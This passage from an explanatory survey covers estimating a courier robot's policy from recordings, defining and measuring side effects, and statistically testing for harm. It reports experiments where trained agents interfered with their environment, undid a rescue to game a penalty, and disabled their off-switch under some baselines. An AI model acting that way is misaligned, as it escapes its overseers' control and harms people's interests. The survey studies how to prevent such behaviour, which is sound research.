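With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate that fits all the recordings matches the robot from start to finish in all but a fraction ρ of runs. If the penalty for a run lies between 0 and R, the estimated average penalty is then off by at most Rρ.

The length H does not appear in this formula because Foster and colleagues directly bound the share of runs with any mistake. Earlier analyses bounded the share of steps at which π̂ is wrong, so they had to allow for every wrong step falling in a different run, which multiplied the error by H.

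Their own theorem also covers a π̂ that acts at random. It uses behaviour cloning with the log loss, the maximum-likelihood method from the previous section, which in effect estimates the whole trajectory distribution. For a deterministic agent, the shortfall is at most

8R ln(2|Π|/δ)/n

with probability at least 1 − δ.

There are 5¹⁰⁰ possible tables for the courier robot, so with δ = 0.05 the logarithm in the short argument is about 164. With 300 recordings, ρ is 0.55, which guarantees only that π̂ matches the robot in at least 45% of runs. Reducing ρ to 0.01 takes about 16,400 recordings. In the earlier example, the Good–Turing estimate was a match in 98% of runs after only 300 recordings. The guarantee is weaker because it has to hold for all 5¹⁰⁰ tables, including those that send the robot to many rare states.

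The number of recordings stays the same for longer runs only if two conditions hold. The largest possible penalty R must not grow with the length of the run, and nor must the number of candidates. A single penalty for a broken vase meets the first condition, but a penalty at every step does not. A robot that uses the same table at every step meets the second, but one with a separate table for each step does not. The formula gives these numbers of recordings for an error of at most 0.1 points, with δ = 0.05:

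| Courier's table | Penalty | Runs of 50 steps | Runs of 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same at every step | At most 1 point per run | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Same at every step | Up to 1 point per step | 82,000 | 164,000 |
| Different at each step | At most 1 point per run | 80,500 | 161,000 |
| Different at each step | Up to 1 point per step | 4.0 million | 16.1 million |

The last row is the setting that Rajaraman and colleagues studied. As in their bound, doubling the length quadruples the number of recordings. Their bound gives 1.1 million recordings for 50 steps, lower than the 4.0 million here, because it limits the average error rather than the error in 95% of cases and does not depend on the number of actions.

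Memory can greatly increase the number of candidates. The camera robot described earlier, with 10 readings and 5 actions, has 25,510 possible histories before its first three actions. If its action can depend on the whole history in any way, the logarithm of the number of candidates is about 41,000. The formula therefore gives no guarantee until there are more than 41,000 recordings, even though each lasts only three steps.

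The true policy must also be among the candidates, a condition known as realizability. This condition fails, for example, if the manager's description of the state leaves out whether the door is shut. Foster and colleagues show that if the best candidate is still wrong in a share ε of steps, the shortfall can be as large as RHε however many recordings there are, so it can again grow with the length of the run. If the best candidate's trajectory distribution is close to the true one in a stricter sense, the extra error does not grow with the length.

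Random policies need more recordings. Foster and colleagues measure the difference between two trajectory distributions P and Q with the squared Hellinger distance, which sums (√P(τ) − √Q(τ))² over all possible runs τ. For behaviour cloning with the log loss, this distance is at most 2 ln(|Π|/δ)/n, where |Π| is the number of candidate policies and n is the number of recordings. The total variation distance is at most the square root of the squared Hellinger distance. With 1,000 candidates and δ = 0.05, this bounds the total variation distance by 0.26 for 300 recordings and 0.026 for 30,000.

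The error shrinks at the slower 1/√n rate only to the extent that the agent's random choices affect its score. If the robot picks at random between two equally safe corridors, the error in its average penalty still shrinks roughly as 1/n, but if one of the corridors has a vase, the error shrinks only as 1/√n. Foster and colleagues prove that no method can avoid the slower rate, even with only two candidate policies. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) lists the minimum number of runs for an error of ε as about H/ε for deterministic agents, when each step scores up to 1 point, and about 1/ε² for random ones.

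Foster and colleagues also tested the theory in simulation. They trained networks to imitate a stick figure that walks and a player of the Atari game BeamRider, and scaled the rewards so that longer runs were not worth more. The imitators did no worse on longer runs. In a third task, closing a sequence of brackets in the right order, the error grew with length. This fits the condition on the number of candidates, because longer sequences need a more complicated policy.

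These guarantees may not carry over fully to machines that move through continuous space, where π̂ almost never returns exactly to a recorded state. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) argues that fitting π̂ to recorded runs guarantees its accuracy only near those runs. Small errors can carry π̂ away from them, so some dependence on run length may be unavoidable.

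Noise is another obstacle. Suppose the recordings come from a test version of the robot that makes a random move 10% of the time, and the manager wants to know what the robot would do without these moves. Only about 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰) of 50-step runs contain no random move. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* proves that the number of recordings needed to imitate the noise-free policy can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even if the observer knows exactly how the noise works. If the observer can choose states and ask the noisy agent what it would do in them, the number of rounds of questions needed grows only as a power of the length.

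### What an observer gains by asking questions

In research on imitation, querying usually means that the learner acts for itself and asks what the expert would do in each state the learner reaches. The building manager could similarly run π̂ in a simulation and ask the robot's maker what the robot would do at each step.

This does not help in the worst case. In the environment with dead ends that Rajaraman and colleagues constructed, a learner that departs from the expert's actions learns nothing more in that run. The best it can do is follow the expert, which gives it no more information than a recording would. Foster and colleagues prove a similar result for an environment with two states, two actions and two candidate policies.

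The estimate can be more accurate if the learner can steer towards informative states. Foster and colleagues add a state to their environment that the expert never visits, but where its action would reveal its policy. Recordings of the expert never include this state, and DAgger, a standard querying method, doesn't steer towards it. A learner that goes there deliberately can identify the policy in a few runs, while the other two methods still have an error proportional to H/n.

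The shut door is such a state for the courier robot. The manager could shut the door and watch one run instead of searching hundreds of recordings for a case where it happened to be shut, but the manager would first have to think of testing that case.

How one measures the expert's effort also matters. The results above count whole runs, but Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count the states for which the expert has to supply an action. Their method picks one random state from each of the learner's runs and asks the expert only about that state. Let μ be the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over afterwards, and let C be the effort of giving an answer relative to recording one step. Their guarantee is better than the one for behaviour cloning if C is well below R/μ. For example, if a run is worth 50 points and a mistake loses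 at most 2, this holds as long as an answer takes much less effort than 25 recorded steps. On several of the simulated movement tasks, which had 1,000 steps per run, their method matched or beat behaviour cloning with half as many labelled states.

Queries can also help a learner that is too simple to represent the expert's policy. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, prove that a learner that can query the expert only needs to represent the expert's Q-values. A learner that has only recordings may need more of them as the number of states or the complexity of the policy grows. In their experiments, queries helped most when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's.

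This result is of limited use for checking side effects because Viano and colleagues' learner is designed to earn as much reward as the expert, not to behave the same way. If two routes are equally fast and one passes a vase, the learner may take the safe route even though the expert takes the one past the vase. The learner would earn the same reward as the expert, but an observer who used the learner's policy as π̂ would see no breakage.

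### Asking when plausible policies disagree

All these guarantees assume that runs start afresh, so that a mistake in one run doesn't affect the next. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, drop this assumption. Their imitator lives through a single history that never restarts, and both the environment and the person it imitates, called the demonstrator, may respond to everything that has happened so far. The imitator works as follows:

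1. It starts with a list of possible policies for the demonstrator and a prior probability for each, and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule whenever it sees the demonstrator act.
2. It ranks the policies by probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the total for that policy and those ranked above it. A smaller α keeps more policies.
3. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any of the remaining policies gives to it, and acts with that probability.
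4. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

If one policy turns left with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.5, the imitator turns left with probability 0.5, turns right with probability 0.3 and asks with probability 0.2. Suppose two policies remain for the courier robot, one that takes the detour and one that waits. They agree when the door is open, so the imitator never asks. At the shut door, each gives probability 0 to the other's action, so the imitator always asks, whereas behaviour cloning or inverse reinforcement learning would guess.

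Cohen and colleagues prove that the true policy stays among those the imitator keeps with a probability of at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior probability. They also show that the imitator asks less and less often. If θₜ is the probability of asking at step t, then the expected sum of θₜ³ over all time is at most

|A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12)

As long as the true policy stays on the list of candidate policies, the imitator's behaviour converges to the demonstrator's. The main theorem then limits the probability that the imitator will cause any event that the demonstrator would be very unlikely to cause. As with a bound on total variation distance, nobody has to specify in advance which events are bad.

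In a simulation that illustrates the method, a travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. There are about 530,000 possible policies, and a client leaves if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. In 20 trials of 32,768 steps each, the imitator made about 487 queries on average, or queries for roughly 4% of the recommendations, and no client left.

The theorems guarantee far less than this. With α = 10⁻¹⁴, as in the example, and equal prior probabilities, the bound on the sum of θₜ³ is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The limit on unlikely events is similarly loose, falling below 1 only for events whose probability under the demonstrator has more than 10¹⁶ zeros after the decimal point. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the dependence on w is a weakness. They also note that the true policy has to be on the list and that choosing α requires an estimate of w.

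The guarantee is also less useful to an observer than to someone who wants a safe imitator. It limits the events that the imitator causes and the demonstrator would not, but some events may still occur only under the demonstrator. The building manager worries about this second case, in which the real robot breaks things and π̂ does not.

Cohen and colleagues announced the result in a forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, and much of the discussion was about how many questions the imitator has to ask. One commenter described a hard case with N policies and N decisions. At each decision, a different policy disagrees with all the others, and at one of them the policy that disagrees is correct and following the others would cause a catastrophe. A learner that can't tell the policies apart has to ask every time, so the number of questions can grow as 1/w. For a detailed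 model of a person, w could be extremely small.

Cohen agreed that the worst case is at least this bad but thought it unrealistic, because most wrong policies make mistakes early and often. In that case, one answer usually rules out a large share of them, and the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of 1/w. The commenter replied that this would need a proof, because the dangerous policies are the ones that predict correctly until a mistake would do the most harm.

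Another commenter sketched a better bound on the number of questions for deterministic policies and two actions. Suppose the dangerous policies have a total prior probability of at most ε, and the true policy has at least δ. The learner acts without asking only if the policies that choose one action outweigh the others by more than ε, or if all remaining policies choose the same action. At first, each answer rules out about half of the remaining probability. Once only about ε/δ policies are left, each answer removes at least one. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.0001, the bound is roughly 107 questions instead of 10,000. But nobody in the discussion could show that ε/δ is small in practice, and one participant thought it might be 2¹⁰⁰ or more.

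Participants also disagreed about whether the result applies to neural networks. One critic objected that it assumes a perfect Bayesian learner, which a trained network is not. Others answered that Bayesian updating represents the training process, not the resulting network. The critic accepted this but still thought that most of the danger lies in how real training differs from Bayesian updating. Another participant pointed out that an efficient training method probably ends up with a single network most of the time. It would then have no other network to compare with, so it couldn't use disagreement between networks to decide when to ask.

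## What counts as a side effect of a policy

With a good estimate of the courier robot's policy, the building manager can predict where the robot will go and how often a vase will break. But some of those vases might have broken without the robot, so the manager needs something to compare the robot's runs with. A definition of side effects therefore includes a baseline, which is the course of events used for comparison, and a deviation measure, which is a number for how far the actual events depart from the baseline.

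### The same recordings from two buildings

Suppose two buildings have the same courier robot, corridor and kind of vase. In both, the robot takes a detour past the vase whenever the door is shut. In the first building, the vase falls only when the robot brushes past it, and then half the time. In the second, the vase is out of the robot's reach, but when the door slams shut, a draught runs down the corridor and topples the vase half the time. In both buildings, the vase breaks in 1 run in 400, just as the robot goes by. If the recordings don't show the draught, each possible recording has the same probability in both buildings.

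The courier that waits at a shut door can serve as the baseline. The side-effect rate is then

P(breakage with the robot's policy) − P(breakage with the baseline policy)

In the first building, the vase never breaks while the robot waits, so the rate is 1/400 − 0 = 1/400. In the second, the draught breaks it just as often while the robot waits, so the rate is 1/400 − 1/400 = 0. The manager can't tell which building the first courier is in from more recordings of it, because that courier never waits. The manager needs runs of the baseline, or a model of the corridor good enough to predict them.

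### Three baselines

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, separated the two parts of the definition and tested them in different combinations. They were training agents, so they subtracted a penalty from the reward for the task:

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β × d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here s′ is the baseline state, d is the deviation from it, and β sets the weight of the penalty. An observer can sum d over a recorded run to get a side-effect score. A bad baseline gives an agent in training an incentive to do the wrong thing, and can lead an observer to prefer the wrong robot.

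The simplest baseline is the state in which the run started. It requires nothing beyond the recording, but it fails when the surroundings change by themselves. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test environments, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry diner, while the agent has to reach a goal elsewhere. Once the diner has eaten, the starting state can no longer be reached, even though the agent didn't cause the change. With this baseline and either of the two more refined deviation measures described below, the agents took the sushi off the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference.

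The inaction baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing from the start. The diner eats in that case too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. This baseline can cause problems when the task is to prevent something. In another test, a vase moves towards the end of the belt, where it will break, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. Some agents using this baseline took the vase off, collected the points and then put it back, because the vase is broken in the baseline and an intact vase adds to the penalty at every step. An observer using the same score would prefer a robot that rescues a vase and then lets it break to one that rescues it and keeps it safe.

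The stepwise inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had skipped only its last action. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. But comparing the actual state with this baseline misses delayed harm. If a robot drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is already falling at the next step and will break whatever the robot does. The usual remedy is to simulate the future from both the actual state and the baseline state, with the agent idle, and compare the results.

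*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) later presented a case where even this remedy fails. A robot opens the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Suppose the robot loses 1 point for a broken vase. Under the stepwise baseline, it loses the point as soon as it opens the door, because the simulated future now contains a broken vase. It doesn't get the point back by closing the door, and it loses another if the measure penalises every change and not just losses. Under the inaction baseline, the robot loses the point only if it leaves the door open.

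Krakovna preferred the stepwise baseline in 2018 but now recommends starting the comparison at the beginning of the run. Closing the door is good because the agent opened it only as a means to an end, but putting the vase back is bad because rescuing it was the task. In the 2020 paper, the task reward has to capture this distinction, which it could do by giving points for every moment the vase is intact. Daniel Filan, the host of the podcast AXRP, doubted in an episode that this would work for larger tasks. A designer could hardly list all the good consequences of a cure for cancer to stop the agent from undoing them. Krakovna agreed that this was an open problem. One could reset the baseline when the agent completes its task, but Krakovna thought this "a bit hacky".

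Inaction baselines also assume that we know what doing nothing means. If a car is on a winding road, doing nothing for a moment means a crash. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car doesn't count as a side effect, as the 2018 paper points out. For the courier, doing nothing could mean standing in the corridor, staying switched off, or having a person carry the parcels. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a proposal of the last kind, which uses as its baseline the expected performance of an agent that always delegates to a human. If a human courier would break the vase in 1 run in 1,000, the robot's side-effect rate in the first building would be 0.25% − 0.1% = 0.15%.

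The choice of baseline also affects how much work the observer has to do. For the inaction baseline, the manager can leave the robot idle for some runs and record what happens. The stepwise baseline requires knowing, for each step the robot takes, what would have happened if it had done nothing at that point. A run of 50 steps therefore needs 50 separate comparisons, which is hardly possible without a simulator.

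### Measuring the deviation

Some tasks require an irreversible act, such as breaking eggs for an omelette. A rule that the agent must always be able to return to the baseline state would forbid making the omelette. Replacing the rule with a penalty doesn't help much if the penalty depends only on whether the agent can return. Breaking the first egg would incur the full penalty, so further damage, such as setting the kitchen on fire, would add nothing to it.

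Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues introduced in 2018, looks at all the states the agent could still reach. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x. It is the expected value of γᴺ for the fastest policy, where N is the number of steps needed and γ is at most 1. The deviation is the average loss of reachability over all states:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σᵧ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

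Suppose a robot can move freely in a room with three vases, and γ is 1. Each vase is intact or broken, so there are 8 arrangements, all reachable while the vases are intact. After the robot breaks one vase, it can no longer reach the 4 arrangements in which that vase is intact, so the deviation is 0.5. The deviation is 0.75 after two broken vases and 0.875 after three. The measure distinguishes one broken vase from three, but each further vase adds only half as much as the one before, which an owner might well object to.

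The test for this uses a box that blocks the agent's way to the goal. The agent can push the box into a corner, where it stays for good, or take a slightly longer path and push it somewhere from which it can still be moved. Either way, the agent ends up on the other side of the box and can't restore the starting position. With penalties based only on returning to the baseline state, the agent pushed the box into the corner under all three baselines. Relative reachability prevented this under all three.

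An exact calculation compares every pair of states. The courier example has 100 states and 10,000 pairs, but the version with 20 doors has about 105 million states and 10¹⁶ pairs. The observer must also know which moves are possible, including those the robot never makes.

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, replaces states with goals. In attainable utility preservation, or AUP, the designer picks n auxiliary reward functions, often at random. The agent learns the Q-values Qᵢ for each, and its reward for an action becomes

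R(s, a) − (λ/n) × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

where ∅ means doing nothing and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose the courier has two auxiliary goals. The first is to put flowers in the vase, worth 10 points. Brushing past breaks the vase half the time, which reduces this value to 5. The second is to reach the lift, worth 9 points if the robot moves now and 8 if it waits. With λ = 1, the penalty is (5 + 1)/2 = 3 for brushing past and (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 for steering around. Brushing past is worth 80 task points and steering around 78, so if nothing else differs, the totals are 77 and 77.5, and the robot steers around.

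AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses. Turner's reason is that a robot that disables its off-switch can achieve more than one that gets shut down, so penalising only losses would not discourage disabling the switch. But penalising every change also discourages improvements. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination and Theory of Mind* (2025) keeps the stepwise baseline and penalises only losses.

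The full method avoided the side effect in all five of Turner's small test environments. When the baseline was the starting state instead, the agent disabled its off-switch and interfered with a pallet on its way to a person. With the inaction baseline, it put a rescued vase back on the belt, and when the penalty covered only losses, it disabled its off-switch. In a test with a movable crate, five random auxiliary rewards were enough to protect the crate.

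Turner and colleagues then tried AUP in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life with billions of states, using a single auxiliary reward that was not chosen for the task. They measured side effects as the difference between the fragile green patterns at the end of a run and what those patterns would have become without the agent, and compared AUP with an ordinary agent trained without the penalty. In one easy building task, AUP had 27.8% of the ordinary agent's side effects. In a harder version where new cells appeared at random, it had 39% and earned 11% more reward. But in a task that involved removing cells, it avoided only about a quarter of the side effects, and in another it earned less reward. When the penalty was too heavy, the agent stopped moving.

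### Keeping later tasks possible

The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues derives a similar measure from the reason people care about side effects, which is that they may want something else done in the same place later. A broken vase matters because someone may want to put flowers in it. The agent gets extra reward for being able to do such tasks. If task i has probability F(i) and would take Nᵢ(s) steps from state s, this reward is proportional to

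Σᵢ F(i) × E[γ^Nᵢ(s)]

By itself, this brings back the sushi problem, because an agent that takes the dish away keeps every task involving sushi possible. The method therefore adds an imagined second agent that follows the baseline policy and then attempts the same task. The real agent gets its reward only when both have finished, so the step count used is that of the slower agent. Since the second agent let the diner eat, it can never complete a task with that dish, and the real agent gains nothing by saving the dish.

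This also gives a precise definition of interference. The agent has a reason to interfere if, with the reward for the present task removed, some other policy does better than the baseline policy. The paper proves that the method with a baseline gives the agent no such reason in deterministic environments, where it creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

The table gives the average number of unwanted acts per run. The last column is for a puzzle with two boxes, and the agent can get them stuck while collecting coins.

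| Extra reward | Sushi taken | Vase broken | Box in corner | Boxes stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| For future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| For future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With three boxes, the exact method ran out of memory. A small neural network that estimated the values could handle that puzzle, but it left about one box stuck per run, compared with three for an agent without the extra reward.

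All these methods require the agent or the observer to know the state of the surroundings. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) argues that this makes them hard to apply to advanced agents, which work in places that nobody can observe completely. An observer who has only recordings also needs a list of tasks that people might want done and a way to work out what the agent could have done from each state.

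### Harm to other people's plans and beliefs

Relative reachability and AUP measure what the agent itself can still do. If the courier moves a stack of folders to another shelf, it can easily move them back, so both measures give a low score even though the person who needs the folders will look on the old shelf and not find them.

*Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) uses that term for changes in what people or other agents know or believe, when the objective does not mention those changes. Someone may lose knowledge or form a false belief, such as thinking the folders are still in place. Even a true belief can do harm, for example if a robot gives away a surprise party.

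The method adds the expected value of the final situation for the human to the robot's reward. This value, V(h, s), depends on the state s and on h, what the human has observed. The same kitchen can therefore have a different value for two people if only one of them saw the robot move the plates.

They tested this in a simulated kitchen, where a robot cooks and a person comes in afterwards without having seen what it did. A robot with an ordinary reward put all the dishes and utensils in the nearest cupboard, and a person looking for the dishes lost 7 points in extra steps. A person who would check only one cupboard never found them. The robot with the new reward took 4 extra steps to put everything back. In another test, the ordinary robot knocked over a "wet floor" sign, and the person slipped and lost 10 points. In a third, it left a cupboard open, and the person saw the expired food inside,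 ate it and fell ill. The new method avoided all of these losses. A version that assumed the person could see everything avoided the losses in the dishes test but not the slip or the illness.

The researchers wrote the human's possible policies by hand, but an observer would have to find out what people want, what they have seen and how they act as a result. The method also does not penalize a false belief that never leaves anyone worse off, although some people would object to the deception itself.

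### Harm from several agents

Some side effects arise only when several robots act together. If two robots carry large shelves through a narrow corridor at the same time, people can't get past, but either robot by itself would leave enough room. The observer therefore needs recordings of both together, or a model of how their actions combine.

*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* divides the joint penalty by asking how much each robot could have reduced it. Let P be the present penalty, P_max the largest possible one, and Pᵢ the lowest that robot i could have achieved by changing only what it controls, such as the size of its load. Apart from a tiny constant, each robot's share of the blame is proportional to

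P_max + (P − Pᵢ)

Suppose the penalty is 1 if two or more large shelves are in the corridor and 0 otherwise. Two robots carry large shelves and a third carries a small one. Either of the first two could have reduced the penalty to 0, so each has a weight of 1 + 1 = 2. The third could not have reduced it, so its weight is 1 + 0 = 1. The first two robots therefore get 40% of the blame each, and the third gets 20% even though it could not have prevented the harm. The formula is a way of training robots to behave better, and a manager who instead wants to decide who is responsible might prefer to leave out P_max.

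It did work for training. In a test with two real robots on a map where some harm was unavoidable, it cut the share of harmful states from 40.33% to 10.33%. Another method, which added concern for others to each robot's reward, raised the share to 46.83%.

An agent can also cause harm through someone else's reaction. If the courier stops in the corridor, a person may step around it and knock over the vase. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) measures how much of an action's effect passes through others. It compares what happened with an imagined case in which the agent takes the same actions, but the others act as they would have if the agent had chosen differently.

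One of their examples is a simulated hospital, where an AI suggests treatments for sepsis and a clinician can override them. The researchers looked at runs that ended badly and picked out single actions whose replacement would have led to success with a probability of at least 0.8. Even when the clinician had a high level of trust in the AI, close to 40% of the replacements of AI actions had an effect of more than 0.75 through the clinician alone. An observer who blamed the AI's treatment for the whole outcome would often be wrong about how the harm happened.

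### Who broke this vase

The manager may also want to know whether the robot caused one particular breakage, and even perfect knowledge of both rates may not be enough to tell. Suppose that in a third building the vase falls in half the runs in which the robot takes the detour, and would have fallen in a quarter of those runs if the robot had waited. The detour therefore raises the rate by 25 percentage points.

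But suppose the vase has just broken on the detour. If every vase that would have fallen anyway also falls when the robot passes, half of the breakages would have happened without the robot, so the probability that it caused this one is 50%. If the robot instead prevents the falls that would have happened anyway, perhaps by blocking the draught, it caused every breakage that does occur. Both cases are consistent with the same two rates, so the probability could be anything from 50% to 100%.

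Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that the effects they study have the same problem and add an assumption to solve it. They treat chance as a hidden number and assume that the possible outcomes can be ranked so that, whatever the agent does, a higher number never leads to a lower-ranked outcome. If "broken" ranks above "intact", a number high enough to break the vase without the robot is also high enough to break it with the robot, so the answer is 50%. Any set of recordings is compatible with some model that meets this assumption, so recordings can't show that the assumption is wrong. In one of their tests, assuming the wrong order made the estimates much less accurate.

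Krakovna and colleagues faced a related problem with their future-task method. Suppose a person walks into the room and knocks over the vase 10% of the time. The agent should not stop the person in those cases, and should not break the vase in the other 90%. Comparing the agent's run with an average over both possibilities would not separate the two cases. In a simulation, one can separate them by replaying the run with the same random numbers and changing only the agent's actions, but this is impossible in a real corridor.

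### Whether a measure can ignore what people value

A side-effect measure that did not depend on human values would be useful because machines may fail to learn those values correctly. If the measure relied on the same learned values as the robot's objective, one mistake in them could cause errors in both the objective and the check on it.

The main objection comes from an example in *Reversible changes* (Armstrong, 2019). A robot passing a swimming pool may knock a bucket of water into it. Somebody will mind if the water is special in some way, but probably nobody will if it is ordinary. The physical change is the same in both cases, so a measure that ignores people's wishes will give both spills the same score. Relative reachability similarly gives a deviation of 0.5 for the first of the three vases to break, whether it is an heirloom or came from a supermarket.

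Turner replied under Armstrong's post that this was the wrong framing and made unnecessary assumptions about how to solve the problem. Turner's approach tries to keep the agent able to pursue the correct objective once people have worked out what that is, rather than judge each change. Damaged factory equipment gets in the way of many goals, probably including the correct one, so preserving the agent's ability to pursue a few arbitrary goals may also preserve its ability to pursue the correct one. The results with random rewards support this for damage that affects many goals at once, but they don't show that it works for the special water, which may matter for only one goal.

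Krakovna told AXRP that a measure probably can't be both independent of values and useful, a point she credited to the researcher Rohin Shah. She did not think this mattered much, since a designer can give more weight to the options people care about. Filan had raised a similar difficulty. A butterfly's wings may change the weather around the world a year later, which nobody would call a side effect, but deliberately steering a hurricane into a city surely is one. Krakovna acknowledged that learning people's preferences about side effects might be as hard as learning human values in general, though a separate measure might be easier for people to inspect.

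Later in the thesis, Turner defines a negative side effect as a loss of potential value for the true objective, which the agent doesn't know yet. If people reveal this objective with probability p at each step, the agent should act as if the reward for state s were

(1 − p) × E[R(s)] + p × E[V*(s)]

where R is a possible objective, V* is the most the agent could achieve under it from state s, and the averages cover all the objectives people might have. Someone has to choose the probabilities of those objectives. If every state is equally likely to be the goal, the result is close to the future-task method and says little about human values. If the probabilities reflect what the people in the building want, the special water can count for more than the ordinary kind.

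A manager responsible for one building can ask the people in it whether a policy had side effects. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) similarly uses human judges to compare two repairs made by agents that fix damage on a computer. The judges consider, among other things, whether either repair caused new harm, such as downtime or legal risk. They don't need a formula for the baseline, but they have to imagine what would have happened without the repair, and they can judge only the harm they know about. One judge criticised an agent for never checking whether its repair had caused new harm.

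## Testing a policy for side effects

After choosing a baseline and a side-effect score, the building manager can test the courier robot in two ways. The direct method is to score each sampled run and average the scores. The indirect method is to estimate the policy from the runs, then compute or simulate the side effects of the estimate, π̂.

### Counting harm in the runs

Suppose each run gets a score between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average over n independent runs is likely to be from the policy's true average:

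P(error ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

For an error below 0.01 with 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be 0.05. This gives n = ln(40)/(2 × 0.01²), or about 18,400 runs. The number of runs grows with the square of the range of the scores, so if a run can score up to 10, the same accuracy takes 100 times as many runs. It doesn't depend on the size of the policy or the length of the runs.

An error of 0.01 is too large for the courier. Its breakage rate is 0.0025, so the manager couldn't tell it from a robot that never breaks anything. Hoeffding's inequality requires 1.84 million runs to reduce the error to 0.001, because it allows for the most variable scores possible, half 0 and half 1. Breakages are rare, so their count varies much less, and roughly 9,600 runs would measure the courier's rate to within 0.001.

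A manager who only wants to know that the rate is low can manage with fewer. If the vase breaks with probability p per run, n runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This is 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a harm never occurs in n runs, the manager can say with 95% confidence that its rate is below about 3/n. This approximation is called the "rule of three", and it works because ln 0.05 is very close to −3. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* explains that medical researchers use the exact formula for small trials in which no patient suffers a given harm.

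The courier has a 47% chance, or (399/400)³⁰⁰, of completing 300 runs without a breakage. The manager would then know only that the breakage rate is probably below 1%. Concluding that the rate is probably below 0.25% would take about 1,200 runs without a breakage, and the courier has only a 5% chance of achieving that.

Thirty clean runs give an upper limit of about 10% on how often the robot breaks the vase, but this limit is not an estimate of the actual rate. The same problem arises in drug regulation. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, official guidance recommends using the rule of three to assign a frequency to side effects that did not occur in trials, which can make some of them look more common than they are.

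A robot with a clean record can have less than a 95% chance of being safe, even when the test gives 95% confidence. Suppose nine out of ten robots on the market break the vase in 0.25% of runs, and the rest never do. About 5% of the bad robots would get through 1,200 runs without a breakage, and so would all the good ones, so 31% of the robots that pass would be bad.

A test that allows no breakages also rejects many acceptable robots. A robot that breaks the vase in 0.1% of runs has only a 30% chance of completing 1,200 runs without breaking it. The manager can improve this robot's chance of passing by making the test longer and allowing a few breakages. A robot that breaks the vase in 0.25% of runs has only a 5% chance of passing each test in the table.

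| Breakages allowed | Runs needed | Chance that a robot with a 0.1% rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 | 30% |
| 1 | 1,900 | 43% |
| 2 | 2,520 | 54% |
| 3 | 3,100 | 62% |

The manager has to choose the test before starting it. If the manager plans for 1,200 clean runs but switches to a longer test after the first breakage, a bad robot gets a second chance to pass.

The same calculation works for a subgroup of the runs, as when drug researchers apply it to patients of one age or sex. About 6 of the 1,200 runs would have a shut door. If the vase survives all 6, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 39% for the breakage rate when the door is shut. The 1,200 clean runs are therefore weak evidence about the detour. If the door were later shut half the time, a breakage rate of almost 20% across all runs would still be consistent with the test results.

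Scoring thousands of runs by hand is slow, so the manager might train a classifier to do it. *Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories* uses a neural network that takes a whole run as input and estimates the probability that it belongs to each category of side effect. The designer sets the maximum share of runs allowed in each category, such as 5% for mild side effects and 0.1% for severe ones. But the classifier's mistakes carry over into the average. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs, the courier's breakage rate will look like 1.25% instead of 0.25%.

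### Going through the estimated policy

A manager who takes the indirect route can easily simulate a million runs of π̂, so chance variation in the simulated runs hardly matters. But more runs don't reduce the error in π̂ itself. If D is the total variation distance between the trajectory distributions of π and π̂, the average penalty can be off by up to D times the largest penalty for a run. Lu and Yi (2026) use the same fact in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* to bound the error in the probability that a run does too much damage.

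For a harm that the manager can name in advance, this route usually takes more recordings. By the argument for deterministic policies in the section on accuracy, making D at most 0.0025 for the courier takes about 65,600 recordings, compared with 1,200 clean runs for direct counting. The two numbers come from similar formulas:

direct: n = ln(1/δ)/ε

indirect: n = ln(|Π|/δ)/ε

Here ε is the limit on the rate or on D, δ is the accepted chance of error (5%), and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. Direct counting only requires ruling out a breakage rate above the limit, while the indirect guarantee requires ruling out every wrong table among 5¹⁰⁰.

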